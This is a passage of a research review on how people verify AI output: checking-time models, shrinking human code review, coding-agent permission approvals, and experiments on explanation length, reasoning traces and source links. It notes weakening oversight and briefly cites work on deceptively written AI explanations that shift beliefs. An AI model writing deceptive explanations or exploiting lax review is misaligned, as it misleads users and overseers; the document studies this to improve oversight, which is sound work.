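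Most of the explanations in these studies described how the AI reached its answer. For example, an AI that judges whether a review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. The highlights may look sensible, but they do not show whether the judgement is right. For a factual question, a passage from a trusted source lets the reader check the answer against it. Fok and Weld therefore consider it largely irrelevant here whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's actual reasoning.

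They compare mazes to a family of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. One is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. However, finding an error may not show that the answer is wrong. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but there may still be another way to the same exit. A household that finds the wrong electricity price knows that the solar answer is unsupported, but must redo the calculation to learn whether the panels pay off.

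By this standard, the solar answer explains some steps much better than others. The reader can check 1,800 times 0.40 in seconds, but step four gives only the number. If the assistant had shown the price beside the matching line of the household's bill, the reader could have caught the error without searching for anything.

In the model, making the original answer twice as easy to search leaves the best checking time at 6.9 minutes but halves the remaining risk. Making the hard version (*k* = 0.05) as easy to search as the original raises the best checking time from zero to 6.9 minutes. A designer who measured only time would see readers slowing down in the second case and might think the easier version was worse.

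No explanation can make every answer easy to verify. Fok and Weld point out that for many common tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, there may be nothing a person can quickly check. People then decide whether to accept the answer based on how reliable the AI seems, so they can again misjudge *q*.

### Errors that are rare

In the model so far, how easy an error is to find depends only on the answer. Laboratory experiments on visual search suggest that it also depends on how often errors occur, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Lijo cites a 2005 study of it by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. He could not look for the effect in his own test because it included almost no planted errors at the lowest error rates.

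If the effect extends from pictures to arguments, readers will catch a smaller share of a model's errors when it rarely makes them, even when they do check. Fewer errors may still get through overall. For example, if the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 2% and the share of those that readers catch falls from 50% to 20%, uncaught errors fall from 10% of answers to 1.6%.

A smaller improvement could raise the remaining risk. Suppose the share of wrong answers in the $100 example falls from 20% to 15%, and the rarer errors take an average of 15 minutes to find instead of ten. Then *qkL* equals *c*, the best checking time is zero, and the risk rises from 10% to 15%. These numbers are invented, and searching a picture is a different task from following linked steps. But the example shows that the remaining risk in the model stays constant only if readers remain equally good at finding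 errors as errors become rarer.

### Review at work as output grows

Professionals who check AI output usually have more than one answer to review. When the number of answers grows but the reviewers' hours do not, time spent on one answer leaves less for the others, which in effect raises *c*. In the $100 example, doubling *c* is enough to reduce the best checking time to zero.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before it is added. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

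The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, while automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

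People did not review less in total, because there were three times as many pull requests, and 21% of the new total is more than 39% of the old one. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review, and most of the extra work received a lighter check.

The decline in human review was partly company policy rather than the reviewers' choice, because late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers also don't seem to have been more lenient with AI code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI work were about as likely to get a human review as the others. After the target was set, the AI-labelled pull requests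 also received about 9% more comments.

The records do not show how carefully anyone read the code. A reviewer who approved it without comment may have read carefully for half an hour and found nothing wrong, or scrolled through it for a few seconds. A comment might identify a serious error or suggest a better name for a variable. The records also do not include the total number of errors in the code, so nobody can use them to calculate what share the reviewers caught.

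The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But people only undo a change after they notice a problem, so this measure misses defects nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so reviewers elsewhere may face a smaller increase.

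Comparing review rates for code written with and without AI can easily mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who was using AI rather than how reviewers treated AI code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without any explicit review, though someone may have read the code without recording a review.

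Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment that measured whether consultants' finished work was right, which these records do not show. They gave the consultants a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. According to figures that Lijo reproduces, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those who also received an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right.

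Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have known its weaknesses and checked little because a mistake in an experiment would have almost no consequences for them. As Lijo notes, the published results fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they varied the stakes or told participants the error rate.

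### Approving an agent's actions

Users of coding agents decide many times an hour how much to check. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

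That is plausible, and it would mean that users who approve automatically can still be overseeing the work. But an interruption doesn't show that the user was checking for errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier.

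Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) makes the case for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. It reports that users approved 97% of the prompts and suggests that many were clicking through without reading. The approval rate alone can't show that, because someone who read every command would also approve 97% of them if 97% were safe. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, and in those sessions the user clearly wasn't reading each command before it ran.

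The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, since one decision about a plan covers many later actions. But users may also reject a plan that has no errors because it isn't what they want, so the two rejection rates do not measure the same thing.

Anthropic also ran a study in which it knew the right decision. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code on a coding task. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

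This decline fits the low-prevalence effect, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. But tiredness and habit would produce the same decline, and the people who answered more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The study did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so it can't separate these causes.

The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. Their *L* was close to zero, so the model predicts they would hardly check. A developer whose own files are at risk might refuse more often, but the 97% approval rate from real use can't show this, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

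## How the length of an answer affects confidence in it

In the model of checking time, a reader checks less if an error seems unlikely (a low *q*) or hard to find (a low *k*). A longer answer could lower both, because the reader may take the extra text as a sign of careful work and also has more text to search. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers need answers that become longer without becoming more accurate.

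### Longer explanations for the same answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of explanations while keeping the answers the same in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. Each model then wrote an explanation of its answer. The 301 participants each read 40 explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

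The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users do not normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model assigns to the option it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence and the readers' confidence match the actual share of right answers. To measure the match, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the ratings into bands and calculated the expected calibration error,

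Σ (*n*/*N*) |*c* − *a*|

where *n* is the number of ratings in a band, *N* the total number, *c* the average confidence in the band and *a* the share of its answers that are right. If readers give a band of answers an 80% chance on average and 55% of them are right, that band is off by 25 percentage points.

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. AUC (area under the curve) measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Someone who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, when 55% are right, has no calibration error, but their ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

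In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The last column of the table comes from a later analysis of the wording.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
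| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence distinguished them fairly well. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may have contributed to overconfidence in some groups. The researchers selected questions to get an even spread of model confidence, and as a result GPT-4o was right on only 63% of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have been too confident. But PaLM2 was right about half the time in both the selected set and the full collection, and its readers had the largest calibration error.

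The second experiment varied the length of the explanations for 179 other participants. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest answers had no explanation, only the answer and a stated level of certainty, in about nine words. The researchers also varied the stated certainty between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", which made nine versions. Every question appeared in each version about equally often, so easier questions can't explain a difference between lengths.

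Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those without reasons. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations is 25, meaning that the data are 25 times as likely if length matters as if it does not. For the difference between short explanations and no reasons, it is over 100. But the extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, and the data are about four times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one.

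Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy. But the longer explanations also contained more arguments, and readers may have responded to those without being able to judge them. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

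### When the wording matches the model's confidence

The stated certainty also affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". But the wording in the experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated an assistant whose wording reflects its confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

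For all three models, calibration and discrimination were better with matched wording than with ordinary explanations. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, so the improvement looks larger than it would on new data. But when they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. A greater weakness is that no participant used an assistant with matched wording, so the study can't show how people would respond to one over time.

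The prompts also changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why it was unsure of a correct physics answer, its explanation ended by naming another option as correct. Some of the readers' doubts may therefore have come from such contradictions rather than from the words "not sure".

Participants were better at judging the model when the wording matched, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. A reader who is warned that option A is doubtful still doesn't know which of the other three is right.

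### Where more text stops making a difference

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, looked for a length beyond which more explanation has no effect. Their participants chose routes with the help of an AI that explained its recommendations in Japanese. In the first experiment, people trusted the AI more and accepted more of its recommendations when it gave an explanation. Trust and acceptance did not differ significantly between explanations of 100 and 300 characters.

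The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly between 100, 300 and 1,000 characters. Length had no effect on trust ratings. Maehigashi and Yamada put the threshold at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. It could be somewhat higher, since they report an increase over 50 characters only for the two longest versions. A null result can also mean a study was too small to detect a difference.

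These results are compatible with those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose short explanations had fewer than 50 words and whose long ones had more. Confidence may rise between 30 and 100 words and then level off. However, the route task had no right answer, so accepting a recommendation could not be a mistake. The experiments therefore show where longer explanations may stop persuading people, but not how length affects their ability to notice errors.

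Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), about 200 people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and neither the type of explanation nor its absence significantly changed their confidence. Average confidence stayed between 5.6 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale in every group, whether the AI was right or wrong. But participants rated confidence in their own decisions, so a high rating could also come from someone who rejected the AI's advice.

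People can also have good reasons to find longer answers more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated their belief in a statement, read an AI response and rated their belief again. Brief responses contained one source, one fact and at most one statistic, and detailed ones contained at least two of each. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatically confident ones were less likely to make people change sides.

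In the factual half of the study, the AI was always right, and the share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80% after people read its responses. Participants who gave more weight to a detailed response were therefore relying on better evidence for a correct answer. Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who judged fewer than half of the factual claims correctly. Because the AI was always right, this removed some of the people who followed it least, so the overall effect of its responses may look larger than it was.

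### Length and error detection

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of an answer affects people's ability to catch errors in it. The 24 participants, who worked in fields such as finance and healthcare, judged GPT-5's answers to 15 items from a modified Watson–Glaser test, a critical-thinking test that employers use in hiring. One item asks whether a statement about free speech and democracy depends on a particular assumption. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged.

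The researchers divided the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. Participants recognized an estimated 25% of the wrong answers as wrong when they were short, 54% when they were medium and 31% when they were long. The table also shows the false alarms, and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length | Error detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% (15–47%) |
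| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% (7–46%) |

Participants rejected right and wrong short answers about equally often, so they could not tell the two apart. They did best with medium-length answers, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted.

The evidence that medium length is best is weak, however. The seven wrong answers were split among three groups, an average of just over two each, so one easy item could account for much of the advantage. The intervals are also wide. A rough calculation from them suggests that detection differs significantly between medium and short answers, but not between medium and long ones. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the analysis allowed for differences between items but not between participants.

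The researchers also did not control the length of the answers. Each item had a single answer, and GPT-5 determined its length. If GPT-5 wrote longer answers for harder items, people would have done worse on long answers even if length itself had no effect. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every question with answers of every length.

All the errors were also of one kind, which a reader could catch by comparing the last line with the analysis before it. One participant commented that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". This comparison would not reveal the wrong price in the solar answer, because the conclusion there follows from that price.

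Finally, even the longest answer in the experiment takes less than a minute to read. The solar answer, at about 100 words, would probably have counted as long. The results are therefore weak evidence about answers that run to several pages, where a reader has far more to search and remember.

### Length as a cue to quality

Readers have some reason to associate length with quality, at least in human writing. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found in its preliminary results that scientific papers with longer reviews tended to receive more citations. A person who writes a long review has usually spent more time on it. Length is weaker evidence of care in a language model's answer, because a model can produce ten pages almost as easily as one, and Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training also encourages longer explanations.

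People may respond to length even when the extra words add no information. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers from a machine-learning conference and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 with filler, such as repeated summaries and copies of the paper's abstract. They assigned 458 people who had reviewed for the conference to rate either an original review or its padded version.

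The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality. On separate five-point scales, ratings rose most (0.83) for whether the review covered everything it should and least (0.25) for whether the reviewer understood the paper. These raters knew the field, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the increases. However, they were judging the quality of reviews, not whether answers were right.

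*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tendency among readers of AI answers. Three researchers evaluated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts, in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They tended to value dense answers with many references, even when the references were unreliable or irrelevant. One complained that a response was "too brief" although it was clear and complete. In another case, Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter mentioned in the prompt did not exist, but then gave a speculative list of changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

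When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, wrote 386. According to Oliveira and colleagues, the quality of the information did not increase in proportion to the length. But the short answer was not reliable either, since LeChat applied the rules for flights.

This is weak evidence about the effect of length itself. The evaluators belonged to the research team, and their colleagues used their scores and comments to infer what had influenced them. The long and short answers also came from different chatbots and contained different information. The evaluators reported an overwhelming cognitive load, so they may have let errors through because they were too tired to check rather than because long answers impressed them.

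### Separating the two explanations

If readers take length as a sign of effort or expertise, they will reject fewer long answers, whether right or wrong, so they should catch fewer errors and raise fewer false alarms. If length exhausts readers, they may miss more errors without becoming more reluctant to object, so false alarms should stay the same.

Steyvers and colleagues' results look more like the effect of a cue, because confidence rose while discrimination hardly changed. Explanations of around 100 words are also probably too short to exhaust anyone, although 40 of them in a row might. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, detection fell from 54% for medium answers to 31% for long ones, while false alarms stayed at about 20%. That looks more like exhaustion, but differences between the items could also explain it.

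Readers may accept a long answer because it looks thorough or because checking it exhausts them. Rates of error detection and false alarms are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because an exhausted reader may give up and accept everything, which lowers both rates, as greater confidence would. Comparing padded and unpadded answers is not enough either, since padded text looks more thorough and also takes longer to read. An experiment would have to vary the apparent length and the amount of reading separately.

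For example, researchers could ask participants to judge answers with and without planted errors. Above each answer, they would state that the model had written either 100 or 2,000 words of working. The answer itself would be either 100 words long or a 1,000-word version with the same facts, the same error if there was one, and added filler. The researchers would assign the statements and versions at random and record reading times and confidence.

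If readers treat length as a cue, the 2,000-word label should raise confidence even among people who read only 100 words. If length exhausts readers, the label should make no difference, but people who read the padded version should catch fewer errors.

Both explanations could be true. Oliveira and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people rely more on cues such as length when they are short of time or under cognitive load. To test this, the researchers could ask half the participants to remember a string of digits while they read. If the 2,000-word label raised confidence more in that half, cognitive load would be making people rely more on length.

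## How seeing the model's reasoning affects acceptance

Longer explanations made readers more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing a model's reasoning might do the same. Anthropic recommends its reasoning summaries as an aid to checking, but careful-looking steps may also persuade a reader who checks none of them. People will accept more right answers whether visible reasoning informs them or only persuades them, but they will accept fewer wrong answers if it informs them and more if it only persuades them.

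### Exam problems that few participants could solve

Palod and colleagues showed one group only the AI's answer. Four other groups of about 25 people saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants first said whether they knew how to solve the problem, and those who claimed to know the answer had to give it. They then saw the AI's answer and judged whether it was right. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

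| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the table reported by Palod and colleagues, showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone, and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no reasoning. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that traces and summaries can make wrong answers harder to detect, but the table doesn't support these conclusions for traces. Both the summary and the arguments for and against led people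 to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summary did so by smaller margins. Palod and colleagues describe the arguments for and against as the only display that did both.

However, the groups were too small to rule out that the trace made people accept more wrong answers. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about 5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7. The trace could have raised or lowered acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 points without the experiment detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise would require nearly 400 judgements of wrong answers per group, which means about 100 people instead of 25.

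By the same rough calculation, the rise in acceptance of right answers is barely statistically significant, but the calculation treats one person's judgements as independent of each other.

A regression in the paper's appendix accounts for differences between participants and between problems. It compares every display with the arguments for and against, so it does not directly test the trace against the answer alone. Compared with the arguments for and against, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone, so the odds for these two displays were nearly equal in this analysis too.

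### Familiar problems and helpful traces

One might expect a reasoning trace to do the most harm to people who cannot check it. The next table breaks down false trust by what participants said about each problem before seeing the AI's answer.

| Display | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
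| Reasoning summary | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

Among people who could not solve the problem, false trust was lowest when they saw the trace. Palod and colleagues warn that the summary was the most harmful explanation for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. Those people did worse with it than with the other three explanations, but better than with the answer alone.

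People who already knew the answer correctly judged whether the AI was right 80% of the time when they saw only its answer, 64% when they also saw its reasoning trace, and 62% when they saw arguments for and against the answer. The extra text may have led some of them to abandon what they knew. These percentages come from few judgements, though, because few participants could solve the problems.

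Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 72% of the arguments for and against, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. Participants therefore found the texts a different model had written afterwards more helpful than the trace itself.

Combining the published percentages shows that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Nearly all of the trace group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore came from traces that people found unhelpful.

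Palod and colleagues take this to mean that convincing explanations make people worse at detecting errors. But participants were asked about helpfulness after they had judged the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

### Arguments for and against the answer

The group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 57% of all answers, the same share as the group that saw only the answer, but more of the answers it accepted were right. Palod and colleagues compare showing both sides to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding.

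The arguments against an answer may not identify a real error. For a correct answer to a calculus problem, the model listed mistakes that someone might make, such as a wrong sign in one of the integrals, but did not find any in the solution. Such a list gives a reader little reason to reject the answer. If the model's objections to wrong answers are more specific, that difference could explain the result, but the experiment did not test this.

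The statistical support is weak, because only two of the regression's 12 comparisons of how well people judged the answers were significant. People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly than people who saw the arguments on both sides (p = 0.032). Those who saw the one-sided explanation had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). Neither difference is significant in the simpler comparison of percentages in the appendix. People who saw the arguments on both sides were no more accurate overall than people who saw the trace, at about 60% for both groups.

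In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those who read explanations worked faster than those who used the search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. To reduce this over-reliance, the researchers had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

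### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study in which 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine. Their average confidence in those nine wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

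Participants said that explanations made them more willing to rely on ChatGPT and that contradictions made them suspicious. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car appeared in 2008 and then that it appeared in 2006. After three more rounds of questions, the participant reached the correct answer. Links to sources also helped. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of these they had checked a source.

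Kim and colleagues then tested these features in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's responses contained an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to justify, so they resemble the one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment more than they resemble reasoning traces.

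| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water (the lungs do), so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

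Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, the increase was 4.6 points without links, which could be due to chance, and 8.7 points with links. The average of the two increases is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7, without links). Explanations made participants much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong.

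By contrast, when answers came without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

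All the links in the experiment were real, and most led to accurate information. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites other research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In one, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. ChatGPT had produced the contradictions by accident and on only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

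### Whether reasoning persuades or informs

A display can persuade and inform at once. Suppose it changes acceptance of right answers by *a* percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by *b*. The average of the two changes, (*a* + *b*)/2, measures how much more willing people have become to accept any answer. Half the difference, (*a* − *b*)/2, measures how much better they separate right answers from wrong ones. (It is also the change in overall accuracy when half the answers are wrong.)

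The table applies this to both experiments. The first four rows compare each display with the answer alone. The last two rows each show the effect of one feature, averaged over the other. For example, the effect of an explanation is averaged over responses with and without links.

| Display | Right answers (*a*) | Wrong answers (*b*) | Willingness to accept | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (Palod and colleagues) | +14.6 | −0.2 | +7.2 | +7.4 |
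| Summary (Palod and colleagues) | +5.6 | −3.2 | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| One-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | +13.6 | +3.8 | +8.7 | +4.9 |
| For and against (Palod and colleagues) | +7.3 | −7.3 | 0.0 | +7.3 |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +8.8 | +6.7 | +7.7 | +1.1 |
| Links (Kim and colleagues) | +3.9 | −8.0 | −2.0 | +5.9 |

The trace seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer and, equally, better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both effects raise acceptance of right answers, but they offset each other on wrong ones, so the unchanged acceptance of wrong answers doesn't show that the trace had no persuasive effect. However, the figures in the last two columns have a margin of error of about 10 points for Palod and colleagues' experiment, so each effect could be zero.

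The margin in the larger experiment by Kim and colleagues is between 3 and 4 points. Their results are good evidence that one-sided explanations persuade people, but show no clear improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The results are also good evidence that people learn from links to accurate sources.

Traces may differ from one-sided explanations because a model writes a one-sided explanation to defend its answer, right or wrong, while a trace may show where the model had difficulty. *ReTrace* (2025) tested a tool for displaying traces. Some participants had more doubts after they saw signs of hesitation and repeated self-checking in the trace, but most of the others trusted the answer more because they felt they understood it. The sample was tiny and the questions were easy, with at least 16 of 18 judgements correct for every display.

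An explanation can also persuade because someone designed it to. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This shows how persuasive a false explanation can be, but an ordinary assistant's mistakes are not designed to deceive.

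Studies of how much people say they trust an AI mostly support the view that seeing its reasoning persuades them. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. Participants saw either GPT-5's answer, the answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full reasoning trace. The researchers had predicted that both the summary and the trace would improve performance. The summary did not change performance, but people who saw it trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. People who saw the full trace did worse than those who saw only the answer.

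The result for the full trace is hard to interpret because both the model and the way the answer was shown were different. The traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, because GPT-5's are not available. The researchers chose problems on which both models did equally well, but the models may still write differently. The researchers also hid the final answer behind a button to encourage participants to think for themselves first, and participants could solve the problem without pressing it. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret because GPT-5 produced both.

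Fernandes and colleagues measured whether participants solved the problems, not how often they accepted right and wrong answers from the AI. An unchanged score could mean that the summary had no effect on acceptance, or that it led people to accept equal numbers of additional right and wrong answers. Participants also had to read the summary, whereas ChatGPT users can often leave it collapsed.

Trust may not reliably predict acceptance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when its reasoning was flawed. Someone who already believes an answer may give a high rating to any reasoning that leads to it.

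Both main experiments suggest that readers learn most from reasoning that looks bad. Palod and colleagues' participants rejected most of the wrong answers when they found the trace unhelpful, and Kim and colleagues' participants were more likely to reject an answer when its explanation contradicted it. The solar answer has no such warning signs, so showing its ten steps to a household that never looks at its electricity bill would probably make the wrong answer more convincing.

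## Which errors readers miss

The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment were accidental. Park, Deng and colleagues planted contradictions and two other kinds of error to compare how often people notice each. They posted their paper, *Critical or Compliant?*, in November 2025 and have since revised it.

### Three kinds of planted error

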